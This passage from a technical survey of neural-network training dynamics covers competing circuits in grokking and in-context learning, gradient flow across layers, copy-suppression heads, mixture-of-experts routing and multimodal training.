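where μ is a lasting disadvantage of in-context learning and C is a penalty for having the private parts of both strategies at once. The strategies also share two components, so training either one improves those components for the other.

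Leaving the penalty aside, the private part of in-context learning receives the gradient of E₁ multiplied by E₂, and the private part of the hybrid receives the gradient of E₂ multiplied by E₁ + μ. Each strategy weakens the other's training signal as it improves, but the effect is unequal. With μ = 0.1, the hybrid still receives a tenth of its E₂ gradient when in-context learning is perfect, so it can slowly develop and take over. With μ = 0, that signal vanishes and in-context learning, the faster strategy, remains. In simulations, in-context learning rose and fell with μ = 0.1 and persisted with μ = 0. These results show that this kind of competition would be enough to explain the pattern, but because the researchers built the penalty into the loss, they don't show that it operates in the transformer.

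The model did lead to a successful experiment. In the original data, the query and the matching character in the prompt were different drawings, which makes matching harder and may put in-context learning at a lasting disadvantage. When Singh and colleagues made the two images identical, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model with feed-forward layers, but in-context learning fades so slowly at that size that even the comparison run had not lost it completely.

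The small-model result depends on the architecture and the data. In two-layer attention-only models, in-context learning emerged with learned position embeddings but not with two other common ways of encoding position. Adding feed-forward layers produced a similar pattern in the main setting, but with fewer images per class, in-context learning disappeared and later returned.

### Grokking and the cost of a circuit

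In grokking, a network first fits its training data while doing poorly on test data, and begins to generalize much later. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to a memorizing circuit that the network learns quickly and a generalizing circuit that it learns more slowly but that needs smaller weights to produce equally large logits. They call this property efficiency and measure the size of the weights by the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

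Efficiency matters because of weight decay. In a simplified version of their model, let w_M and w_G be the strengths of the memorizing and generalizing circuits, and let P_M and P_G be their parameter norms at a strength of 1. Both circuits add the same amount to the correct logit on training examples. In a two-layer circuit, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c², so the squared norm grows in proportion to the strength, and the loss is

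L = cross-entropy(w_M + w_G) + ½λ(w_M·P_M² + w_G·P_G²),

where λ is the strength of weight decay. If e is the probability that the network gives to wrong answers, the net push on each strength is

memorizing: e − ½λP_M²

generalizing: e − ½λP_G².

Both circuits receive the same error signal, so only weight decay distinguishes them. Suppose λP_M² = 0.02 and λP_G² = 0.01. The memorizing circuit learns first and grows until e falls to 0.01, where its net push is zero. The generalizing circuit still has a net push of 0.005, and as it grows, e falls below 0.01 and the memorizing circuit begins to shrink. Eventually only the generalizing circuit remains, with e at 0.005.

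The memorizing circuit delays the competing circuit by removing most of the error, which is a form of gradient starvation. But weight decay keeps the memorizing circuit from removing all of the error, and then shrinks that circuit once the other can produce the same output with smaller weights. Without weight decay (λ = 0), the net push on both circuits is the same, so nothing in this model weakens the memorizing circuit.

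Varma and colleagues simulated a model of this kind. When the generalizing circuit learned more slowly but was more efficient, they saw grokking. When it was less efficient, the network never generalized. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the network generalized without a delay.

### Changing the size of the dataset

A memorizing circuit needs more weight to store more examples, while a generalizing circuit can handle them without extra weight. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient. In the model above, this is the dataset size at which P_M equals P_G, and it doesn't depend on λ.

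The experiments tested the prediction with one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, here 113. Some networks were trained on random labels to measure memorization by itself. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while networks that relied almost entirely on the generalizing circuit did not.

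They next continued training networks that had already generalized, using only a small part of the original data. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. This threshold was almost the same across a range of weight decay strengths, as predicted. The generalizing circuit could still answer every remaining training example, so its error signal did little to push the network away from it. But memorizing fewer examples takes smaller weights, which weight decay favors.

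Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be similarly efficient and might coexist. At least 6 of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 examples ended with intermediate test accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because the theory also allowed one circuit to displace the other completely.

Grokking can also occur without weight decay, though usually more slowly, and Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may also favor efficient circuits to some extent. In the Markov-chain experiments, memorization replaced the generalizing circuit even though Gibson and colleagues used a small amount of weight decay. Memorization had a lower prediction loss there, so the error signal favored it. In grokking, both circuits can fit the training data almost perfectly, so weight decay determines which one prevails.

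### Neurons that grow while others shrink

A simpler network shows grokking at the level of individual neurons. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 rectifiers to multiply three of 40 inputs, each +1 or −1. The network had to learn which three were relevant. When it began to generalize, the weights of six or eight neurons grew rapidly and those neurons soon determined nearly all its predictions, while the weights of the others shrank. The same pattern appeared with a tenth of the weight decay and with four relevant inputs.

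Their loss is zero whenever the correct answer has a margin of at least 1, so an example beyond that point produces no error signal. This makes the role of weight decay easy to identify, because once every training example has passed that point, only weight decay changes the network. It shrinks the weights until some margins fall below 1 and the error signal returns. Merrill and colleagues describe the change as competition between the small group of neurons and the rest, but they didn't remove the larger group during training to see whether the smaller one would grow sooner. Their measurements are therefore consistent with competition but don't prove that one group held back the other.

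### Competing representations in modular addition

Different versions of the same solution can also compete. A network can add numbers modulo 59 by placing them around a circle, like hours on a clock. It can go around in steps of one, two or more, which gives 29 different circles, each with its own frequency. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a network that represents each number as a vector and passes two of these vectors through ordinary neuron layers. The random initial vectors contained all 29 frequencies in similar amounts, but usually only three to five remained after training.

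Frequencies that were stronger at the start survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. To test whether this relationship was causal, the researchers changed the strength of one frequency before training. That frequency nearly always survived when it was much stronger than the others and rarely survived when it was much weaker. Frequencies that shrank more slowly in the first few steps were also more likely to survive.

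The error gradient reaching the number vectors peaked around step 100 and was close to zero after step 1,000. From then on, weight decay was the main influence on each frequency's strength. When Ding and colleagues removed weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. With more weight decay, fewer frequencies survived. The early gradient may therefore have helped select which frequencies survived, but weight decay was needed to eliminate the rest.

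The surviving frequencies also depended on one another. When the researchers removed all but one frequency from a trained network, it could no longer add. With two it still made large errors, and with three its loss was close to zero. A single frequency is enough in principle, yet a network that began with only one developed others and ended with four. A network that began with the two frequencies that had become strongest in an earlier run learned the task with just those two, but two randomly chosen frequencies were not enough. The researchers also modeled how the frequencies' strengths changed, using linear equations in which some pairs help each other and others compete. The equations fit well, but that doesn't establish that one frequency caused another to shrink.

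These accounts would be harder to apply to a language model. Varma and colleagues expect such a model to contain many kinds of circuits for different abilities, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that vary widely in speed and efficiency. The sharp changes in modular addition depend on a clear gap between one fast, inefficient group of circuits and one slow, efficient group. If many circuits fall in between, one could gradually replace another without a visible jump in performance.

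## Measurements of layers and attention heads in ordinary training runs

Researchers rarely know which circuits to look for in a large network trained on ordinary data, though they usually do in a toy task. They therefore measure the parts that the large network's architecture defines, such as layers and attention heads. One of the oldest findings from these measurements is that a layer's depth affects how much of the training signal reaches it.

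### Vanishing gradients and residual connections

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a matrix of derivatives at every layer it passes. In a plain network, where each layer takes only the previous layer's output as input, the effects of these multiplications compound. If each layer halves the signal, about a millionth of it remains after 20 layers, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. If each layer instead increases the signal by half, it grows more than 3,000-fold over the same 20 layers, which is known as an exploding gradient. When the gradient vanishes, the first layers receive almost no information about how to lower the loss, even though they share that loss with the last layers.

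Better activation functions, starting weights and normalization all helped, yet plain networks deeper than 15 to 20 layers remained hard to train, according to Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. Residual networks solved much of the problem by having each block of layers add to its input instead of replacing it:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ).

If δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to hᵢ, the chain rule now gives

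δᵢ = δᵢ₊₁ + (∂Fᵢ/∂hᵢ)ᵀ δᵢ₊₁.

The first term passes back unchanged, however small the block's own derivative is, as it does in a transformer's residual stream.

### Residual blocks as successive corrections

Addition also changes what a block can most usefully do. If the blocks' outputs are small, a first-order approximation of the loss after K blocks is

L(h_K) ≈ L(hᵢ) + Σⱼ Fⱼ(hⱼ) · ∂L/∂hⱼ,

where the sum runs over the blocks from i onward. A block lowers the loss when its term is negative, which means that its output points against the gradient at its input. Training therefore encourages each block to take a step downhill from wherever the earlier blocks have left the representation. All the blocks descend the same loss, but each has a different error left to correct.

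Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four residual networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the cosine of the angle between each block's output and the gradient of the loss. The cosine is −1 when a block moves the representation in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The average was negative for every block and generally more negative for later ones. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the representation most. Removing the first block ruined the predictions, while removing most later blocks had little effect. The late blocks mainly affected borderline examples, where a change of less than ten percentage points in probability would switch the prediction between right and wrong.

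The negative cosines are not very surprising. If many small blocks together lower the loss, their terms must add up to a negative number, so most of the terms must be negative. The measurement describes how a network processes an image rather than how its parameters change, but it helps explain how a late block can come to do something quite different from an early one even though both receive the same loss.

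### What the error signal contains at each layer

Error signals can be interpreted in terms of words as well as measured for size. The logit lens, a common way to interpret a vector inside a language model, multiplies the vector by the model's output matrix to see which words it would make more likely. Katz and colleagues apply the same multiplication to error signals. At the top of the network, leaving normalization aside, the error signal is a weighted sum of the vectors for the words in the vocabulary. Each word's weight is the error signal at that word's score, and only the target word's weight is negative. Gradient descent subtracts this sum, so it pushes the network's output toward the target word's vector and away from the others.

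One study assigned a new answer to each of 100 prompts and computed one gradient per prompt in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. For "Obama grew up in" with the new answer "Paris", the error signals at most layers of the smallest GPT-2 model translated into "Paris" or related words such as "Macron". The signals varied much more in size than in content. In the largest GPT-2 model, the large signals occurred in the first layers at the words naming the subject, and around the second quarter of the layers at the last word of the prompt. Signals nearly everywhere else were close to zero.

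The same analysis suggests how a feed-forward layer stores an answer. The layer's first matrix determines how strongly each neuron responds, and its second determines what each neuron writes to the residual stream. The update to the first matrix adds copies of the layer's current input to a neuron's weights, or subtracts them, which changes how the neuron responds to similar inputs. The update to the second moves what the neurons write toward the target word. Katz and colleagues call this "imprint and shift". They tested it by skipping backpropagation and adding the product of the input and the target word's vector to one matrix. On 1,000 prompts, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as established editing methods, though it transferred less well to paraphrases than the best of those methods.

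In this setting, different layers received much the same target at very different strengths. Their objectives differed in the mild sense that they weighted examples and tokens differently. However, the evidence comes from single corrections to already trained models, using plain gradient descent, and doesn't cover attention layers. The logit lens is also least reliable in the early layers, where the signal could differ most from the final target because it has passed through the most other components.

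### Late layers that contribute little

Residual connections prevent the signal from vanishing in the first layers, but in language models the weak layers now tend to be the late ones. Most current models use pre-layer normalization, or Pre-LN, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(LN(xₗ)).

At the start of training, every layer therefore adds an output of about the same size to a stream that keeps growing. If each output has length 1 and points in an unrelated direction, the stream has length √l after l layers. After 100 layers its length is 10, and one more output can turn it by only about 6 degrees. Later layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that weight decay discourages this.

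This growth also affects the backward pass, because normalization divides by the size of the stream. A layer's derivative is therefore the identity plus a term that shrinks as the stream grows. Under the assumptions of the previous paragraph, the squared length of the error signal increases by a factor of roughly 1 + 1/l as it passes back through layer l. In a 100-layer network, the fourth layer would receive an error signal about 4.5 times as long as the one the last layer receives.

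Measurements show that gradients in Pre-LN models are weaker in the later layers. *Mix-LN* (2024) compared two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalization. Early in training, gradients shrank in the later layers of the Pre-LN model and nearly vanished in the early layers of the Post-LN model, which normalized after each addition. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) also found weak gradients in the deep layers of Pre-LN models, and disproportionately large ones in the shallow layers.

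A layer with smaller gradients does not necessarily learn more slowly. Adam rescales updates, so a layer whose gradients are always five times smaller still takes steps of about the same size. The stronger evidence is about what the late layers end up doing.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, removed one layer at a time from several open models and retested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing a layer beyond the 18th often had little effect. In BERT-Large, an older Post-LN model, removing late layers did the most damage. Two small models that differed only in where they normalized showed the same contrast, which is good evidence that the placement of normalization is a cause of the difference.

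Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models that differed only in depth, with the learning rate tuned for each. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10%. The 16-layer model had 13 effective layers, the 24-layer model had 15, and the 32-layer model had 18. Doubling the depth from 16 to 32 added five effective layers and eleven ineffective ones, though the deepest model still predicted text best. The test is strict, because a layer that makes an essential but linear change also counts as ineffective.

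Whether late layers are underused depends on the measure. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than those in the first. Skipping a second-half layer had little effect on the layers above it or on the predictions for later words, but it affected the prediction of the current word about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers seemed to work fairly independently, each slightly adjusting probabilities that were already mostly set. This resembles the behavior of the late blocks in the image classifiers. It also helps explain why removing such layers can leave multiple-choice scores almost unchanged, since small changes in probability often don't change which answer is most probable.

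The causes of this pattern are less clear. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the growth of the stream and propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. This lowered the loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same scaling on 400 billion tokens and found no benefit. Its loss was 1.97, against 1.96 for the ordinary model, and it relied even less on its late layers. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models stopped improving only after 256 layers and got worse at 512. Limiting the growth of the stream is therefore not enough to make depth useful.

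Other designs change how layers read from and write to the residual stream. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that a 48-billion-parameter model with such a design had more even gradients across depth and scored higher on every task tested. Because the design changes the forward computation as well as the gradients, the higher scores could come from either.

Kapl and colleagues also grew models during training, starting with 4 layers and repeatedly inserting copies of the middle layers until the models reached full depth. The finished models had the same architecture as a conventionally trained one and almost the same loss, but they used their layers differently. On one reasoning test, the conventional model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The better of the two growth methods also raised the score on math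 word problems from 13.75 to 18.59.

In the growth experiment, a late layer in the conventional model starts with random weights, and the output depends on many other untrained layers. In a grown model, the layers nearest the output begin training when the network is shallow, and the inserted layers begin as copies of trained ones. Each part is therefore trained on a different sequence of conditional losses, although the global loss is the same. The experiment doesn't identify which of these differences matters, because it compares only the finished models, not the gradients their layers received.

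### Layers whose movement raises the loss

A more direct way to study training is to divide every change in the loss among the parameters. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, call this Loss Change Allocation. For one training step from θₜ to θₜ₊₁,

L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) ≈ Σᵢ (∂L/∂θᵢ) · (θᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − θᵢ,ₜ).

Each term is one parameter's allocation, the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter times the change in that parameter. A negative allocation means the change helped lower the loss. If the slope is −2 and the parameter rises by 0.01, its allocation is −0.02. The researchers computed the slopes on the entire training set, although each training step used only a small batch. To correct for curvature, they averaged the slopes at the start, middle and end of each step with weights of 1, 4 and 1, and subdivided the step if the error was still too large. The allocations then add up to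 the real change in the loss, and one can sum them over a layer or a whole training run.

Only slightly more than half the parameters helped reduce the training loss at a typical step. The average was about 58% in a small network for handwritten digits and between 50% and 51% in a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. No group of parameters was consistently harmful. Uber's *Introducing LCA* (2019) reports that the most helpful parameters in the residual network helped 53% of the time and the least helpful 48%. Most parameters swung back and forth, and the average weight changed direction about every seven steps.

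In the residual network, these swings did not cancel out when summed over whole layers. In all ten runs with ordinary gradient descent, the first and last layers had positive totals, so their own movements raised the loss over the course of training. All the other layers lowered it.

This can happen even though all layers follow the gradient of one loss. The researchers trained with momentum, which moves each parameter along a running average of past gradients. At the usual setting of 0.9, those gradients are nine steps old on average. If updates to the other layers have since changed a layer's gradient, that layer can keep moving in a direction that no longer reduces the loss.

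The swings don't cancel because the slope of the loss can change before the parameter returns. Suppose a parameter b contributes ½kb² to the loss, where k depends on the other layers. With k = 4, b drifts from 0 to 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.02. The other layers then reduce k to 2, which lowers the loss by 0.01, and the method credits that decrease to them. When b returns to 0, it lowers the loss by the remaining 0.01. The method therefore assigns b a total of +0.01, even though b ended where it started, and assigns the other layers −0.01.

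Lan and colleagues tested this explanation by lowering the momentum of only the last layer, so that it responded to more recent gradients. Its total went from positive to strongly negative, almost in proportion to the reduction in delay. The totals of the layers next to it then became positive, since those layers now lagged behind. The shorter steps that result from lower momentum at the same learning rate don't seem to explain the change, because cutting the last layer's learning rate to a tenth only made its total similar to that of a frozen layer.

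A layer with a positive total may still be learning something useful. Freezing the last layer at its random starting weights lowered the final loss, but freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less. The pattern also varied between networks, and in the simple digit classifiers every layer reduced the loss. All these networks were small image classifiers, so it is unclear whether the same happens in language models.

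Another result suggests that the layers share a signal. In the digit classifier, all three layers often did the most to reduce the loss on a particular digit at exactly the same step. This happened 9.4 times on average, compared with 0.4 times when the researchers shifted each layer's record at random by up to two steps.

### Heads that lower what other heads raise

Loss Change Allocation concerns how parameters move during training. Whether the trained parts work against one another is a separate question, and some attention heads clearly do. McDougall and colleagues describe heads in mature language models that lower the logits of words promoted by earlier components, which they call copy suppression. If an earlier head has copied a word from the prompt into the prediction, a suppressing head attends to the same word in the prompt and lowers its logit. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya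 and Blondin, 2026) builds on this work.

Copy suppression can also produce self-repair, in which later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones, as McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a word's logit and a later head subtracts 40% of what earlier heads added, leaving a net contribution of 1.8. If a researcher deletes the copying head, the later head has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by 1.8 instead of 3. The network seems to have repaired 40% of the damage, although no part of it detected any. Removal experiments, including some of those on late layers, can therefore understate what a head or layer normally contributes.

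Training on one loss can produce a head that raises a logit and another that lowers it, instead of making the first head copy less, perhaps because the two heads are active in different contexts. For example, a copying head might give a repeated word a probability of 60% in two equally common kinds of context. If the word is correct 80% of the time in the first kind and 40% in the second, the average error signal at its logit is −0.2 in the first and +0.2 in the second. A head that writes the same amount in both receives an average signal of zero, so it stops changing. A head that is active only in the second kind receives +0.2, so training makes it lower the logit, which counteracts the first head and makes the predictions more accurate.

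### Copying before suppression

In their October 2026 study, Dahiya and Blondin tracked this kind of opposition through training, using saved checkpoints of three Pythia language models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands someone a drink, and the model has to name the recipient. The researchers measured the logit of the correct name, Mary, minus that of the repeated name, John.

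All three models became worse at this task before they became good at it. At their lowest, after 1,000 or 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, they preferred the right name in only 32%, 29% and 36% of the prompts, where guessing would give 50%. General prediction continued to improve. In the smallest model, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68 between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of the smallest model with different starting weights, data order or random seeds. The dip was only in the preference between the two names, and at the low point the smallest model's first choice was almost always some other word.

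To find the cause, the researchers looked for heads that favored the repeated name at the low point. They selected the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. They replaced each head's output at the last word with its average output on prompts in which no name was repeated. This removed what the head had taken from the particular prompt without inserting another name. The preference for the right name improved in all three models. They also changed the name that these heads read at its first mention and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The heads' contribution shifted toward the substituted name, so they were copying a specific name and not just raising the logit of names in general.

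The researchers then identified the head in each finished model that did most to favor the right name, and traced it backward through training. In the smallest model, this head directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated name at the low point and had almost no effect on that name's logit. A thousand steps later it directed 85% of its attention to the repeated name, and by the end 93%. Transplanting only the finished head's parameters into the early model reversed that model's average preference. The table gives the resulting changes in the logit difference, where positive numbers favor the right name.

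| Model | Early: copying heads replaced with their average | Early: finished suppressing head transplanted | End of training: suppressing head replaced with its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | +0.80 | +1.60 | −2.66 |
| 410M | +0.29 | +2.58 | −1.76 |
| 1B | +0.38 | +1.53 | −1.59 |

The transplant supplied between 35% and 68% of the improvement that training eventually produced. With the suppressing head's output replaced, the finished models still chose the right name in 78%, 90% and 99% of cases, so other components must also contribute.

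The copying result is weaker than the transplant result. Under a stricter measure, the right name had to gain on both the repeated name and an unrelated third name. All three models again improved, but the uncertainty interval excluded zero only for the two smaller ones. Two GPT-2 models and OLMo showed related reversals during training, but there was no evidence that they used the same circuit.

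### An opposed objective or a correction

These findings suggest that we don't need opposed training objectives to explain why heads oppose each other in ordinary training. A suppressing head learns from the same next-word loss as every other head, and the replacement test shows that its output improves predictions on this task. The copying heads didn't need an opposed objective either, since a name that has already appeared is often a good guess in ordinary text. The global loss kept falling while the models got this unusual kind of sentence wrong.

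The head's conditional loss could still be called "opposed" in a weaker sense. Once other heads have raised a word's logit too far, the best setting for the remaining head lowers it, just as b learned to cancel part of a in the two-number example. Having an opposed objective in this sense means correcting the other heads' excess.

The timing supports the idea of a correction. Copying was already strong when suppression was almost absent, and the transplanted head helped at exactly the stage when there was an excess to correct. Self-repair is also consistent with this idea, since a head that corrects an excess should do less when the excess is gone.

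But the suppressing head might instead have learned a rule about the sentence, such as that a person just named as the giver is unlikely to be the receiver. That rule would be useful even if no other head copied names. The transplant doesn't show which explanation is right, because the copying heads were active in the models used. Repeating it with those heads' outputs replaced would help, because a head that corrects copying should then have much less effect, while a head that applies the rule should still make the repeated name a less likely prediction.

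Some opposition between heads may also be an accident of the starting weights. When two heads write along the same direction, many combinations of their contributions give the same total and the same loss, including ones in which a large positive contribution offsets a negative one. Examining the finished models doesn't reveal whether training favored a particular combination or reached it by chance. Replacing a head's output with its average doesn't reveal this either, because the other heads have adapted to that head's presence.

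A component's final role can be the opposite of its earlier one. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the smallest model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name. At the low point, this raised the logit difference by 0.95, so the state had been harming the prediction. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the difference by 4.12, so the state was now helping the model choose the right name. Anyone who examined only the finished model would miss the earlier harm.

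Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once copying has made the wrong name likely, or the training data may favor this order for other reasons. They write that to find out, researchers would have to change the data or intervene during training to alter how copying develops, and then measure the effect on suppression.

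## Experiments on networks with built-in modules

Designers build some networks from separate parts, each with its own parameters and often its own inputs. Researchers can then measure the training signal to each part without first identifying the parts' boundaries.

### How a router divides the gradient

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a transformer's feed-forward layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The design is common in large language models because it adds parameters without adding much computation per token. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues used up to thousands of experts in one layer.

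For a token with vector x, the router computes a score zᵢ = rᵢ·x for each expert, where rᵢ is a learned vector. It keeps the K highest scores and typically converts them with softmax into shares pᵢ that sum to 1. The layer's output is Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. If δ is the error signal at the layer's output, the chain rule gives

error signal at expert i's output: pᵢδ

derivative for score zᵢ: pᵢ(δ·Eᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ δ·Eⱼ).

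In a mixture-of-experts network, gradient descent raises the scores of experts whose outputs lower the loss more than the weighted average does. An expert outside the top K for a token has a share of zero, so neither the expert nor its router vector receives any gradient from that token. For small changes, an expert's conditional loss depends only on the tokens sent to it. Single neurons show the same on-and-off pattern in networks of rectifiers and in locally competitive networks, where only the most active neuron in each small group passes on its output and receives a gradient.

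Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that a token changes the chosen expert's input weights and its router vector along the same direction, the token's input vector x. Both therefore become weighted sums of the tokens that the expert has processed. In three open models, tokens with higher router scores produced stronger responses inside the selected experts. The researchers replaced the learned router with a running average of each expert's past tokens and sent each new token to the expert with the most similar average. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose only modestly, so much of what a router learns may be a summary of its own earlier assignments.

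### From a small lead to a monopoly

Suppose two experts, A and B, each output one number, starting at 0, and the target is always 10. The layer uses both experts, the loss is half the squared error, and the router and experts learn at the same rate in very small steps. The router initially gives A a share of 51%. Solving the equations for this case gives the following course of training:

| A's share | A's output | B's output | Remaining error |
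|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 55% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| 72% | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 85% | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 97% | 10.2 | 4.1 | 0 |

At first, A receives 51% of the error signal and B receives 49%, so A's output grows slightly faster. A's output is then closer to the target, so the router raises A's share. This increases A's gradient and reduces B's, and the gap widens until the error is gone. With an exactly equal split, both experts would have reached 10.

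B keeps a 3% share because softmax never gives an expert exactly zero. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) proves that every expert in this kind of model ends with a positive share. If the layer used only the highest-scoring expert, A would receive every token from the start and B's share would stay at 0.

A suppressed expert also recovers slowly, even when it would now do better. When its share is small, the derivative for its score is small, and changing the score has little effect on the share. Xu and colleagues show that with two experts and a steady advantage for the suppressed one, recovery time is inversely proportional to its starting share. Recovery from 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as long as recovery from 1%.

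Real tokens differ, so the router doesn't send them all to one expert at once. But Shazeer and colleagues observed the same feedback in practice: routers tended to converge on the same few experts, which trained faster and were then selected even more. The global loss may do little to prevent this, because the error in the example reaches zero with B almost unused. The wasted capacity matters only on tasks that one expert cannot handle alone.

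### Balancing the load

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, commonly

αN Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is its average router probability before the top-K selection, and α sets the strength. With two experts, fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum times N is 1.48, compared with 1 for an even split. Counting tokens has no useful derivative, so the gradient passes only through Pᵢ and mainly lowers the probability of the busiest experts. It reaches the router and the layers before it, but not the experts in the same layer, whose outputs don't appear in the formula.

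This second objective contains little information about the task. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) notes that such losses depend on router scores and overall counts, so they cannot indicate which other expert would have predicted a token better. Balancing losses also give every router vector a gradient from every token, including tokens its expert never processed. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters, one with a balancing loss and one without. The average cosine similarity between router vectors, measured in three layers, was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. The first model also had a penalty on large router scores, so the balancing loss may not account for the whole difference.

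*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative, developed at DeepSeek, that adds no gradient. The router adds a bias to each expert's score only when selecting the top K experts. After every batch, the method lowers the bias of experts that received more tokens than average by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of the others. The router still uses the original scores to compute the shares that multiply the experts' outputs.

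Compared with a balancing loss, this lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with 3 billion. The busiest expert's load fell from 72% above average to 4% above in the smaller model, and from 52% to 4% above in the larger one.

The researchers attribute the better perplexity to the absence of interfering gradients, but later results from DeepSeek suggest another explanation. Their balancing loss was computed separately on each sequence, which discourages the router from sending a passage of computer code, say, mostly to a few experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares that approach with a loss computed over a whole batch:

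| Model size | Loss per sequence | Loss per batch | Bias method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.258 | 2.253 | 2.253 |
| 3 billion | 2.085 | 2.080 | 2.080 |

The batch version matched the bias method's validation loss even though it still sends balancing gradients to the router. The increase in loss in these experiments therefore seems to come mostly from requiring balance within every sequence. The bias method still affects what experts learn, because it changes which tokens reach each expert and therefore that expert's conditional loss.

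### What experts specialize in

Using experts equally does not make them learn different things, because a router that assigned tokens at random would also balance the load, and every expert would learn from the same mixture of data. In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models on several text-classification tasks at once and measured specialization as the share of each expert's total gradient size that came from its dominant task. Balancing losses evened out the load but hardly changed this share. Adding a router loss that rewarded grouping examples with similar gradients raised the share and improved average accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. A low share is not always a fault, because different tasks can produce similar gradients.

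The router's assignments of tokens to experts settle early in training. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), agreement with the final choice of experts rose sharply in the first few thousand steps and exceeded 70% in most layers by the midpoint. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also found early settling, which was stronger when the training data contained repeats. Feedback between the router and experts would produce this pattern, but it could also occur if the router quickly found a good way to divide the tokens.

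Experts appear more or less specialized depending on the model and the measure. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing on Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts were used measurably more for one language than the other, versus about a quarter in a Nemotron model. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that rank among the most used in more than 80% of subject areas.

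Several 2026 papers agree that experts rarely correspond to whole subjects, but they describe the experts' roles differently. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that each expert handles a scattered collection of very narrow domains. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as performing precise operations, such as completing word endings or closing brackets and other formats. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal vectors, which need not match human categories. These descriptions are compatible, because a division of tokens among experts lowers the loss only if it improves predictions.

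### When a second input makes a network worse

Networks that combine several kinds of input, called modalities, usually have a separate branch for each modality, and the branches meet near the output. Such a network should do at least as well as its best branch, since it could give the other branches zero weight.

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found the opposite in *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?*, using Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 videos of 400 human actions. They trained networks on video frames, audio and optical flow (a record of how the image moves), separately and in combination. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) made similar comparisons in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, using CREMA-D, where the network identifies emotions in short clips of actors speaking, and VGGSound, where it classifies everyday sound events.

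| Dataset and inputs | Joint network | Best single input |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, video and audio | 71.4% | 72.6% (video) |
| Kinetics, video and optical flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (video) |
| Kinetics, audio and optical flow | 58.3% | 62.1% (optical flow) |
| Kinetics, all three | 70.0% | 72.6% (video) |
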